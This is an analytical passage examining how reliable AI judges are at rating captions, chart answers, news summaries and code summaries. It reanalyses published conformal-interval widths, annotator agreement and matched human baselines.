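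A simpler explanation is that the labels are more spread out on ChartQA than on WIT. The width depends on the prediction errors, and for a linear prediction with correlation r, their standard deviation is that of the labels multiplied by √(1 − r²). This factor is 0.86 for ChartQA and 0.99 for WIT, so using the judge's scores reduces the spread by about 14% on ChartQA and hardly at all on WIT. To produce widths of 3.08 and 2.38 respectively, the ChartQA labels would have to be about 1.5 times as spread out as the WIT labels, assuming the errors have a similar shape. That is plausible, since an answer about a chart is often plainly right or wrong.

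With a correlation of 0.507, the judge is also only modestly good at ranking chart answers. If scores and labels were normally distributed, it would put two randomly chosen chart answers in the right order about 67% of the time, compared with 55% on WIT.

Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing answers in pairs when intervals are wide. But a judge's score correlation across a whole task does not show whether it can choose between two answers to the same question. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, tested judges on both scoring and pair comparison. LLaVA-1.6-34b had its highest score correlation of all 14 tasks on ChartQA, at 0.318, but it agreed with people on only 38% of chart pairs when ties were left out, its lowest agreement on any task. GPT-4V did well on both, with a correlation of 0.645 and 85% agreement. These results are a reason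 to test a judge's comparisons directly before switching to them from scores.

### How people labelled the two benchmarks

Six of the researchers who built MLLM-as-a-Judge rated its answers. They worked independently after detailed tutorials, with instructions to ignore an answer's length and the name of the model that wrote it. They also cross-checked each other's work, so the labels may be better than one unsupervised person's first impression.

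Chen and colleagues give no agreement figure for the 1–5 ratings, so how much the annotators varied is unknown. In a small check with 50 examples, ten annotators largely agreed on whether GPT-4's comparisons were correct but differed more when scoring its analyses. That task was different from rating the original answers, but the result suggests that people disagree more on scores than on simple verdicts.

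Annotators can reasonably disagree on the rating question, because a single number has to reflect an answer's relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and level of detail. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they divided the answers among the six annotators. If each annotator took particular tasks, readers couldn't tell from the table of widths whether a task was unusually hard or its annotator unusually erratic.

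Wada, Kaneda and colleagues (2024) introduced Polaris in *Polos*, recruiting 550 people through a crowdsourcing service. About eight people rated each caption on a five-point scale, considering its fluency, relevance to the image and how well it described the details. This question also combines several qualities, but the captions average only nine words, so raters have less to weigh. Wada and colleagues removed raters who answered extremely quickly or always gave the same rating.

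Pooling ratings did not remove every error. Wada and colleagues examined 100 cases in which their own automatic metric differed substantially from the human score, and attributed nine to mistakes in the human ratings.

It is unclear how many ratings each label in the comparison is based on. Kumar and colleagues say Polaris has three or more annotators per caption. Their set of 8,726 captions is not the same size as any of the three parts into which Wada and colleagues divided the data. The test set has 26,123 samples. If each sample is one rating and the captions came from the test set, each label would average about three ratings rather than eight.

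Xiong and colleagues trained LLaVA-Critic on about 113,000 evaluations, many scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and report that this data does not overlap with any evaluation benchmark. They used MLLM-as-a-Judge to test the judge on unfamiliar tasks, and they do not list Polaris among their training sources.

However, the judge's training included about 5,300 examples of scoring detailed image descriptions, a task similar to Polaris. Another 9,300 examples used the scoring prompt of MM-Vet, one of the 14 tasks in MLLM-as-a-Judge and the second narrowest in the table. Some of the judge's advantage on Polaris could therefore come from familiarity with this kind of task, even if no test items leaked into its training data.

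### Could the number of annotators explain the difference?

The √m bound is 2.83 for eight annotators and 1.73 for three, both well below 4.5. But the bound is a guide rather than a proof, because it assumes that the distribution of errors has the same shape on both benchmarks. The shape differs here, since the judge's score equals the label on 81% of Polaris captions but only 32% of MLLM-as-a-Judge answers.

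Squared errors give a firmer test because they add up in the same way whatever their shape. From the shares of errors of each size, the judge's average squared error is about 1.96 on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 0.36 on Polaris. Suppose that the judge error J and the annotator variance A were the same on both benchmarks, and only the number of annotators differed:

J + A = 1.96 and J + A/8 = 0.36

Subtracting one from the other gives A = 1.83. But the total variance of the labels in MLLM-as-a-Judge, including real differences in quality between answers, is only 1.62. Annotator noise cannot exceed the total, so the number of annotators cannot be the whole explanation. With three annotators per caption, the required noise would be even larger, at 2.4.

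The correlations lead to the same conclusion. If the judge were equally good on both benchmarks, and noise alone reduced its correlation from 0.906 to 0.402, the reliability of a single label would be (0.402/0.906)², or just under 0.20. Any noise remaining in the Polaris labels would lower this figure. Yet Gemini reached a correlation of 0.459 with the same single-annotator labels, which would require a reliability of at least 0.21 even if Gemini were a perfect judge, and more for a realistic one. GPT-4V's average correlation across tasks in Chen and colleagues' tests, 0.490, points to a reliability of at least 0.24, and its result on charts to at least 0.42.

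Comparing judges on the same labels also helps to separate judge error from label noise, because label noise shrinks every judge's correlation by the same factor. On WIT, LLaVA-Critic's correlation of 0.164 is 28% of GPT-4V's 0.579. Since GPT-4V's true correlation with the consensus can't exceed 1, LLaVA-Critic's can't be much above 0.28, however noisy the labels are. Its low correlation on that task is therefore mostly due to judge error.

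### The captions with the lowest rating

Kumar and colleagues describe the ratings in Polaris as more balanced than those in MLLM-as-a-Judge. Their own results imply the opposite. LLaVA-Critic matched the label on 99.6% of the captions labelled 1, but on no more than 64.2% of the captions with any other label. For overall agreement to reach 80.9%, the share p of captions labelled 1 must satisfy

0.996p + 0.642(1 − p) ≥ 0.809

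so at least 47% of the captions have the lowest label. Taking the judge's average error, its bias and its agreement within one point into account as well, the share is probably 60% or slightly more.

This is surprising because a caption gets the label 1 only if its average rating is below 1.5, which means more than half its raters chose the lowest rating. The captions came from ten standard captioning models, and Wada and colleagues present the broad range of human judgments as one of the dataset's strengths. They also converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Kumar and colleagues' rounding rule starts at 1.0, so the conversion between the two scales is worth checking.

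The correlation of 0.906 is unusually high too. In *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly on Polaris ratings. It reached a Kendall correlation of 0.611 on the Polaris test captions, while GPT-4o reached 0.582. Kendall's measure compares the order of pairs and usually gives lower values than Pearson's. For normally distributed scores, 0.611 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.82. LLaVA-Critic apparently did better than that with no known training on Polaris.

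Whatever the reason for so many low labels, they make it easier to produce narrow intervals. When the judge gives a caption a 1, the label is probably also 1 more than 90% of the time, so an interval of almost no width is enough. If 60% of the intervals had zero width, the other 40% would need to average 1.7 points wide to produce the overall average of 0.68.

We can roughly correct for this because the published results include the judge's scores at each label. From these, we can calculate how well the judge would have done on Polaris if the labels had occurred in the same proportions as in MLLM-as-a-Judge.

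| LLaVA-Critic-7B | MLLM-as-a-Judge | Polaris, reweighted | Polaris, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 32% | 46% | 81% |
| Agreement within one point | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Average absolute error | 1.03 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with labels | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Changing the proportions closes about 70% of the gap in exact agreement and half the gap in average error, but only a quarter of the gap in correlation. The judge is still better at rating captions than at rating the mixed answers in MLLM-as-a-Judge, though by much less than the published agreement suggests. The widths can't be corrected this way because they depend on each item's log-probabilities.

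The remaining gap still mixes the effects of the number of annotators, the difficulty of the task and the judge's training. A wrong caption for a photograph is often easy to spot, whereas a wrong answer about a chart may be fluent and detailed but mistaken about one number. LLaVA-Critic gave a 1 to only a third of the answers that people had rated 1 in MLLM-as-a-Judge. More annotators per answer would not have helped it detect the mistakes in the rest.

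### Phi-4 shows the opposite pattern

With Phi-4 as the judge, Kumar and colleagues found wider intervals on Polaris than on the single-annotator benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge. The average width was 3.60 on 924 Polaris captions, compared with 3.13 on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The judge's correlation with the labels was also lower on Polaris, at 0.128 compared with 0.303. When they switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and ran it on all 8,726 captions, it gave 72% of them a 4. Its correlation with the labels was 0.036, and the width was 2.96.

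Pooled labels and a simple task were not enough to produce narrow intervals. On Polaris, Phi-4's intervals were 5.3 times as wide as LLaVA-Critic's, which is larger than the 4.5-fold difference between the benchmarks. This conflicts with the conclusion that the model matters less than the task and the labels. The three judges look similar on MLLM-as-a-Judge partly because none of them predicts that benchmark's labels well.

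The figure of 3.60 needs some caution. Given the label shares estimated above, a fixed interval from 1 to 4 would contain nearly all the Polaris labels. That interval requires no judge and has a width of 3, so it is narrower than Phi-4's intervals. The calibration half also had only about 460 captions, and the 924 captions may not be typical of the rest.

In the full set, a judge whose scores were almost unrelated to the labels had intervals about 3 points wide on Polaris, close to the 3.11 points that a fixed interval would need on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Without a useful judge, the two benchmarks are therefore about equally uncertain. LLaVA-Critic's intervals on Polaris are narrow because it can predict those particular labels.

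### The missing control

One could measure the effect of pooling on Polaris alone by keeping the captions and the judge the same and changing only the number of ratings per label. The data for this appear to exist, since Kim and colleagues report that Polaris contains repeated image–caption pairs scored by different annotators, and that they averaged these scores for their own training. They count 16,014 different pairs, and the dataset has 131,020 ratings, or about eight per pair.

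The researchers would draw one rating at random for each caption and use it as the label in both the calibration and the test half. They would then retrain the R2CCP network, recalculate the intervals and repeat the draw many times. Next, they would do the same with averages of two, four and eight ratings. The judge would not have to score anything again. Kumar and colleagues report that calibration takes less than ten minutes per judge once they have the log-probabilities.

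If the intervals were 0.9 wide with single ratings, pooling would explain very little of the difference between the benchmarks. If they were close to 1.9 wide, pooling would have narrowed them by nearly the full factor of 2.83 normally possible with eight annotators. The judge's squared errors at each number of ratings would also give separate estimates of J and A for captions.

A second version could select captions so that each label is as common as in MLLM-as-a-Judge. This would show how much of the narrow width comes from the many captions with the lowest rating.

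Neither version would show how noisy the labels in MLLM-as-a-Judge are. To measure that, several new annotators would have to rate a sample of the benchmark's answers, ideally from tasks as different as ChartQA and WIT. If they agreed closely about the chart answers, the wide intervals on ChartQA would be due to the judge. If they disagreed, even a much better judge would have wide intervals on single ratings.

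## News summaries rated by three people: the criterion changes the interval

The two image benchmarks differ in texts, tasks and numbers of raters, so it is hard to tell what widens an interval. In SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries, the same three experts rated every summary on four criteria, so the criterion changes while the texts and raters stay the same. Two studies have calibrated judges on these ratings. In both, interval widths vary more between criteria than between judges, but the intervals for consistency are the narrowest in one study and almost the widest possible in the other.

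### Three experts and five crowd workers

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected summaries of 100 news articles from 16 summarization models. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- **Coherence:** the sentences build into a well-organized whole.
- **Consistency:** the article supports every statement in the summary.
- **Fluency:** the individual sentences are grammatical and easy to read.
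- **Relevance:** the summary contains the important content and nothing superfluous.

The three experts had all written academic papers or a thesis on summarization. Five crowd workers also rated each summary. Fabbri and colleagues hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk and accepted only workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%.

After the first round, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowd workers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.49). In a second round, the experts could see each other's scores as they re-examined ratings that differed by more than two points, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Part of this rise came from correcting obvious mistakes, but Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could also have pulled scores towards the first-round average. The three ratings are therefore not independent, and their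 remaining disagreement may understate the noise in their mean.

The averages of the two panels were almost uncorrelated. Random error can't explain this. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.83 for the mean of five crowd workers and 0.88 for the mean of three experts. Two panels measuring the same quality this reliably should correlate at about 0.85. *HaRiM+* (2022), which introduced an automatic measure of summary quality, also plotted the two sets of averages against each other and found no apparent relation.

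The crowd workers gave similar scores on all four criteria, perhaps because they were rating an overall impression. One summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera" but got its facts right. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Averaging five such ratings reduces random noise but doesn't make the workers apply the criteria as the experts did. Both studies below use the expert ratings.

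### Narrow intervals for consistency, wide ones for coherence

Sheng and colleagues used the mean of the three expert ratings as the label, so the labels are spaced a third of a point apart. They tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judges. For each judge and criterion, they compared nine interval methods. They calibrated each method on a random half of the summaries, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 30 splits. Seven methods fit a statistical model to the judge's log-probabilities, and the other two build intervals directly from the judge's probabilities for each rating.

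R2CCP, the method used on the image benchmarks, belongs to the first group. Sheng and colleagues found that it balanced coverage and width best. Its coverage was between 89% and 91% in every case below.

| Criterion | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 2.30 | 2.44 |

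An interval can be wide even when three ratings are pooled. For GPT-4o mini, the intervals for coherence are 3.8 times as wide as those for consistency, although the summaries and the experts are the same. Changing the judge changes the width by at most 0.32. The order of the criteria is also the same for all three judges with each of the seven fitted methods.

Some of the difference comes from the experts, who disagreed most about relevance and coherence. For comparison with the judges, Sheng and colleagues picked one expert's rating at random for each summary and built an interval around it to cover the mean of all three experts' ratings. These intervals were 0.67 wide for consistency, 1.33 for fluency and 2.00 for both relevance and coherence.

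We can use these widths to roughly estimate how much annotator noise remains in the labels. If the raters are independent and the annotator variance is A, the gap between one rating and the mean of three has variance 2A/3, and the noise in the mean has half that, A/3. That noise alone would produce an interval about 2.00/√2 = 1.41 wide for relevance and coherence. If errors are normally distributed, the noise in the mean would account for about half the variance behind GPT-4o mini's interval for relevance and 30% for coherence.

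These shares could be too low because the experts saw each other's scores, or too high because the intervals for one expert could only grow in steps of two-thirds of a point and covered more than 90% of the labels. Still, most of the uncertainty about coherence seems to come from the judge.

### Sets that contain almost every rating

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used a smaller sample of SummEval, with 30 articles and eight summaries of each. Their four judges were GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1. Each judge gave a whole-number score without an explanation, and the label was the experts' mean score, rounded to a whole number.

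Their method is the basic form of split conformal prediction, with the judge's own score as the prediction. The prediction set for a new summary contains every whole-number rating within the calibrated threshold of that score. If the threshold is 1, a score of 4 gives the set 3, 4 and 5, while a score of 5 gives only 4 and 5 because the scale ends at 5.

| Average labels per set | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
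|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

The sets for fluency and consistency contain nearly all five ratings, so they are almost useless. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, and that people should be sceptical of scores on these two criteria whichever judge they use.

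The judges differ more here than in the other study. Coherence sets average 3.04 labels for Llama and 4.51 for GPT-4o mini. Part of this difference comes from the whole-number scale, on which a small change in the errors can move the threshold by a full point. Lowering the target from 90% to 80% reduces GPT-4o mini's average coherence set to 2.98 labels.

A set of three neighbouring ratings spans two points, so subtracting one from the set size makes the two studies roughly comparable. This table shows averages over the judges in each study.

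| Criterion | R2CCP width | Width of sets around the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| Coherence | 2.45 | 2.9 |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 3.9 |
| Consistency | 0.66 | 3.8 |

The studies' results agree on relevance and differ moderately on coherence. On fluency and consistency, the sets cover four to six times as much of the scale as the R2CCP intervals do.

### Why the results conflict

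This is probably because R2CCP learns from the human labels how to adjust the judge's scores, while the other method uses the scores unchanged. If a judge gave 2 for fluency to every summary the experts rated 5, its error would always be three points. The threshold would then be 3, and the set around a score of 2 would contain all five ratings. R2CCP would correct the offset, and its interval would have almost no width.

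Sheng and colleagues' own results allow a test of this explanation, because they report the judges' errors both before and after the relearning. After it, they take the midpoint of each R2CCP interval as a corrected score. For GPT-4o mini, the average absolute errors were:

| Criterion | Judge's raw score | Midpoint of the R2CCP interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coherence | 1.06 | 0.72 |
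| Consistency | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| Fluency | 1.98 | 0.49 |

The raw errors rank the criteria in the same order as Gupta and Kumar's average set sizes, from relevance to fluency. After the correction, consistency has the smallest error and coherence the largest, as in the R2CCP widths. Both columns use the same judge and labels, so the conflict between the two rankings doesn't depend on the two studies' different samples or judges.

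OrdinalAPS, one of the two methods that use the judge's own probabilities, starts from the judge's most probable rating and adds neighbouring ratings until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. Calibration can lengthen these intervals but can't move their starting point. With the DeepSeek judge, OrdinalAPS reached about 90% coverage on all four criteria, with interval widths of 2.13 for relevance, 2.51 for consistency, 2.52 for coherence and 3.76 for fluency. Switching from R2CCP to OrdinalAPS made the fluency intervals four times as wide and removed consistency's advantage.

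With GPT-4o mini, OrdinalAPS covered only 14% of the fluency labels. This is so far below the guaranteed coverage that something in the procedure must have failed, which makes DeepSeek's results the better evidence.

Judges tend to score these summaries too low. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 700 SummEval summaries to six judges, whose scores averaged 3.94 over the four criteria, compared with 4.29 for the experts. Instructions to be extremely strict lowered the average to 3.67, and instructions to be lenient raised it to 4.23. The strict wording increased the root-mean-square error from 0.68 to 0.88, but the average rank correlation with the experts hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. Strict wording would therefore probably enlarge sets built around raw scores, even though the judges ranked the summaries about as well as before.

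The prompts probably contributed to the offsets in both studies. Gupta and Kumar's prompt names the criterion but does not define it, so a judge rating "consistency" is not told that the word means agreement with the article. Sheng and colleagues publish their relevance prompt, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, but not their fluency prompt. If the fluency prompt used a shorter scale, that would explain part of the two-point error. It would not explain the wide fluency sets in Gupta and Kumar's study, where the prompt specified a scale from 1 to 5.

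### Labels close to 5

Relearning the scores can remove a constant offset, but it can't make a poor judge informative. The intervals for consistency and fluency are also narrow because most of the labels are nearly identical. Narsupalli, Chandra and colleagues (2024), in *ReFeR*, found that more than 1,300 of the 1,600 consistency labels (over 81%) were 5, as were more than 1,100 of the fluency labels (about 69%). Coherence and relevance labels vary more. The summarization systems' average coherence ranged from 2.28 to 4.18, while most averaged above 4.8 for consistency.

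Gupta and Kumar also noticed that the summaries are uniformly fluent, and suggest that this leaves little variation for a judge to detect. That can explain a low correlation but not a wide prediction set, because labels that hardly vary are easy to predict. The average label for both fluency and consistency is about 4.7, so fewer than 10% of labels can be below 1.5. A fixed set of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would therefore cover more than 90% of the labels in the full benchmark without any judge. That set is smaller than the ones built around the judges' scores, which contain 4.8 or 4.9 labels on average.

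Judges that give high scores to everything also benefit from concentrated labels. In Song and colleagues' tests on SummEval, the small model Gemma3-4B had a typical error of 0.46, compared with 1.09 for GPT-4o mini, but its rank correlation with the experts was lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.48. These figures suggest that uniformly high scores mainly reduce the error, whereas Narsupalli and colleagues argue that such scores from small models produce higher correlations on this benchmark.

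The R2CCP intervals for consistency depend on this concentration. Sheng and colleagues calibrated the method on SummEval and applied it to DialSumm, a set of 1,400 dialogue summaries that three people had rated on the same criteria. Coverage for consistency fell to between 18% and 24%, depending on the judge, while the intervals were still about 0.6 wide. Coverage for relevance stayed between 82% and 87%. The texts and raters changed along with the labels, so concentration may not be the only cause. But the network had apparently learned to predict a consistency label near 5, which no longer worked on the new data.

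With calibration on DialSumm itself, consistency had the widest intervals of the four criteria for all three judges, with widths of 1.74 to 1.86. Coherence, which had the widest intervals on SummEval, had the second narrowest on DialSumm, so neither criterion is inherently easy or hard to judge.

Narrow intervals can also miss many of the summaries with factual faults, which are the cases that matter most. Fewer than 300 of SummEval's 1,600 summaries have a consistency label below 5, meaning that at least one expert found a fault. With 90% coverage, the intervals can miss 160 summaries, which could include more than half of the faulty ones. GPT-4o mini's errors fit this pattern. Its corrected scores have a smaller average absolute error for consistency than for relevance, but a larger mean squared error (0.51 compared with 0.42). Squaring gives large errors more weight, so some consistency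 scores must be far off.

### Width as a measure of difficulty

Gupta and Kumar interpret the size of a prediction set as a sign of how hard an item is to judge. Across all judges and criteria, set size and the judge's actual error had a rank correlation of 0.576, but the correlation was weaker within each criterion: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Most of the overall correlation comes from differences between criteria. These are built into the method, which sets each threshold from the errors on that criterion, so a criterion with large errors gets large sets.

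For a given judge, criterion and threshold, set size depends only on the judge's score. With a threshold of 3, scores of 2, 3 and 4 produce sets of five labels, while scores of 1 and 5 produce sets of four. Gupta and Kumar found that different judges tended to give large sets to the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on every criterion except coherence. They attribute this to the difficulty of the documents. The correlations could also arise because the judges gave their highest or lowest scores to the same summaries, and those scores are weak evidence of whether a summary was hard to rate.

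Gupta and Kumar also asked the judges to compare summaries in pairs, and looked for cycles in which a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. For Llama, two-thirds of the articles had at least one cycle on fluency, compared with one-third on coherence. Gupta and Kumar treat this as independent evidence that fluency is hard to judge, but cycles are more likely when summaries are almost equally good, as most are on fluency. The pattern is also not uniform, since GPT-4o mini had its fewest articles with cycles on consistency.

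The R2CCP interval widths are no better as a measure of difficulty. For all three of Sheng and colleagues' judges, the corrected scores had their weakest rank correlations with the experts' scores on fluency and consistency, the two criteria with the narrowest intervals. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.33 for fluency and 0.46 for consistency, but 0.51 for coherence and 0.55 for relevance, where its intervals were wider.

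Relevance and coherence have wide intervals with both methods, so individual scores on these criteria are uncertain whether or not the judge's offset is corrected first. For consistency and fluency, the interval's width needs to be compared with the width of an interval made from the labels alone. The difference would show how much the judge contributes, and calculating it requires no further ratings. Coverage of the low-rated summaries should be reported separately, because a judge used to screen for factual errors has to find those summaries, and the intervals can reach 90% coverage overall without covering them.

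## Code summaries and commit messages: comparing the judge with a held-out human

An interval shows how far a judge's score may be from a human rating, but not whether a person would have come closer. Finding that out requires a human baseline, and researchers often use the annotators' agreement with one another as that baseline. This makes judges look better than they are, especially on items where people disagree.

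### Judges look best where people disagree

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped benchmark items by how many annotators gave the same rating. Within each group, they compared how well people agreed with one another with how well the judge agreed with the pooled label. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people labelled each pair of sentences for whether one follows from the other, the same task as in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each pair 20 times, and they used its most common answer. The table also shows results for coherence in SummEval, with Mistral Large 2 as the judge. All agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

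| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs: all | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| News summaries: all | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| All three experts agree | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Two agree | 66% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| All three differ | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

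Sonnet scored only 0.83 on the unanimous pairs, where a judge that reproduced the majority's view would score 1.00, although it seems as good as a person over all sentence pairs. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, was given a pair about three women in suits walking past a building. All five people thought it followed that the women were travelling on foot, but Llama answered every time that this was undetermined.

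Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that even random answers can appear to beat people on disputed items. Suppose two people label items yes or no, and we keep only the items on which they disagree. Their alpha is about −1 because they never give the same answer. A coin flip matches each of them half the time, so its alpha with either person is about 0.

Using a single annotator's label can also change which judge comes first. Among the 19% of summaries on which the experts gave three different relevance ratings, Mistral had the highest rank correlation with the median (0.42), followed by G-Eval, a judge based on GPT-4 (0.40), and Sonnet (0.36). When one expert's rating replaced the median, Sonnet led with 0.22 and Mistral fell to 0.19. In the appendix's single-annotator results, which apparently come from another random draw of ratings, G-Eval led with 0.31 and Mistral came last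 with 0.25.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement and comparing the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's. For coherence, this comparison showed that the experts' median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries, while Mistral almost never gave a 5. A judge that tends to give middling scores therefore does worst on very good and very bad summaries, which are the ones the experts agreed on most.

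### How much disagreement one figure hides

He and colleagues sorted the items in three software engineering benchmarks the same way. The code summaries come from *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* by Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025). Three people from a group of nine with computing degrees rated each summary for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The commit messages come from *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* by Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025). Six volunteers rated how well each message describes the code change ("What") and explains the reason for it ("Why"). In the third benchmark, nine students rated the readability of Java code.

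The table gives each group's share of the items, with people's alpha in brackets.

| Criterion | All items | High agreement | Partial agreement | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 51% (1.00) | 45% (0.53) | 4% (0.03) |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 32% (1.00) | 56% (0.55) | 12% (−0.02) |
| Commit messages, What | 0.57 | 8.5% (1.00) | 46.5% (0.76) | 45% (0.24) |
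| Commit messages, Why | 0.69 | 21% (1.00) | 29% (0.83) | 50% (0.40) |
| Readability | 0.23 | 48% (0.35) | 45% (0.12) | 7% (−0.02) |

People's alpha for "Why" is 0.69 overall but only 0.40 on the half of the messages that are contested. Crupi and colleagues expected their use of the median to make little difference because their raters agreed well. That is reasonable for content adequacy in Java, where only 4% of summaries are contested, but less so for the commit messages.

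The shares of contested items are not comparable between benchmarks, because the definition of "contested" depends on the panel. A code summary counts as contested if all three ratings differ, and a commit message if the highest and lowest of six ratings are at least two points apart. One stray rating is enough to make a commit message contested. If each rating independently had a 10% chance of being two points off, 47% of six-person panels would contain at least one such rating, compared with 27% of three-person panels. Some of the 45–50% could therefore be annotation error, which is impossible to distinguish from genuine disagreement using the range alone.

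### Why the usual comparison favours the judge

Zeng and colleagues concluded that their best judge, GPT-4, was close to human level. Its correlation with the average of the six ratings was about as high as the correlations between pairs of raters. But the average is an easier target than one person's rating:

1. Suppose the ratings of any two people have a correlation of 0.50, and the judge is exactly as good as one more person. Its correlation with each rater is then also 0.50.
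2. Averaging six people's ratings cancels part of their noise. The judge's correlation with the average is 0.65.
3. The usual comparison sets this 0.65 against the 0.50 between two people, so the judge appears to be better than a person.
4. Now hold out one person and compare their ratings with the average of the other five. The correlation is again about 0.65, and the judge's advantage disappears.

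He and colleagues build their matched human baseline on the fourth step. They compare each rater with the median of the other raters, combine the results for all raters into one alpha, and compare that with the alpha between the judge and the pooled label.

On readability, Mistral Large reached an alpha of 0.28 with the pooled label. It appeared to do better than people, who reached 0.23 with one another, but it fell short of the matched baseline of 0.40. With only 124 pieces of code, the shortfall was not statistically significant. The calculation above would also give 0.40 for nine raters whose ratings have a correlation of 0.23.

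Nine comparisons set the best judge of an original study against its raters, counting Java and Python summaries separately. The usual comparison favours the judge in two of them, readability and "Why", while the matched baseline favours people in all nine. The difference for "Why" is small, at 0.78 for a held-out human and 0.75 for GPT-4.

The judge still has a slight advantage because its target pools one more rating than the held-out human's. In the example above, the advantage is 0.01 with six raters and about 0.03 with three. Treating the judge as one more rater and comparing individuals in pairs avoids the problem. On readability, the average alpha was 0.18 between two people and 0.11 between the judge and a person. The pairwise gaps were within 0.07 of the matched gaps in all nine comparisons.

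The baseline matters most for the contested messages. On "Why", GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's alpha with one another was 0.40. A held-out human reached 0.57. GPT-4's lead of 0.06 over that human could be due to chance, but the pairwise comparison gives it a small, significant lead of 0.07.

### Choosing items by their disagreement

A matched human baseline is still biased when the same ratings also decide which items are contested. In the contested group of code summaries, all three raters gave different scores, so a held-out rater can't match either of the others. The judge could match one of the three, as could a fourth person. This selection lowers the human baseline even if the raters are as good on these summaries as on any others.

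On contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label for content adequacy was 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the matched human baseline was close to zero. The gap (the human baseline minus the judge's alpha) was −0.43 in both languages, which at face value is a large lead for the judge.

To test this, He and colleagues had each of the three raters take the judge's place in turn, while the other two decided which summaries were contested and provided both the baseline and the pooled label. The human judge had gaps of −0.48 in Java and −0.39 in Python, compared with −0.26 and −0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries and against the same two raters. An ordinary rater therefore had a larger lead than the model, so the model's lead is not evidence that it judges contested summaries better than people do.

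With six raters, He and colleagues could run another control, in which three raters decided which messages were contested and the other three supplied the baseline and the label. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. With this control, GPT-4's lead on contested "Why" messages shrank from 0.06 to 0.03.

Selecting unanimous items has the opposite effect, because people's agreement on them is 1.00 by construction. When unanimity was judged from the other five raters' labels, a held-out human's agreement on the unanimous commit messages was 0.93 for "What" and 0.76 for "Why". GPT-4 was still significantly worse. In a similar check on readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement code fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. The gap of 0.17 that Elangovan and colleagues found on unanimous sentence pairs probably exaggerates the judge's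 weakness for the same reason.

### Newer models

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, using the prompts from the original studies. The table shows alpha over all items. The original judge is GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

| Criterion | Held-out human | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
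|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages, What | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
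| Commit messages, Why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The newer models are not consistently better than the original judge. All three do better on "What" but worse on "Why" and readability. Opus 4.8 is ahead of the original judge in four of the nine comparisons, and the other two models are ahead in two each. None matches the held-out human on any criterion.

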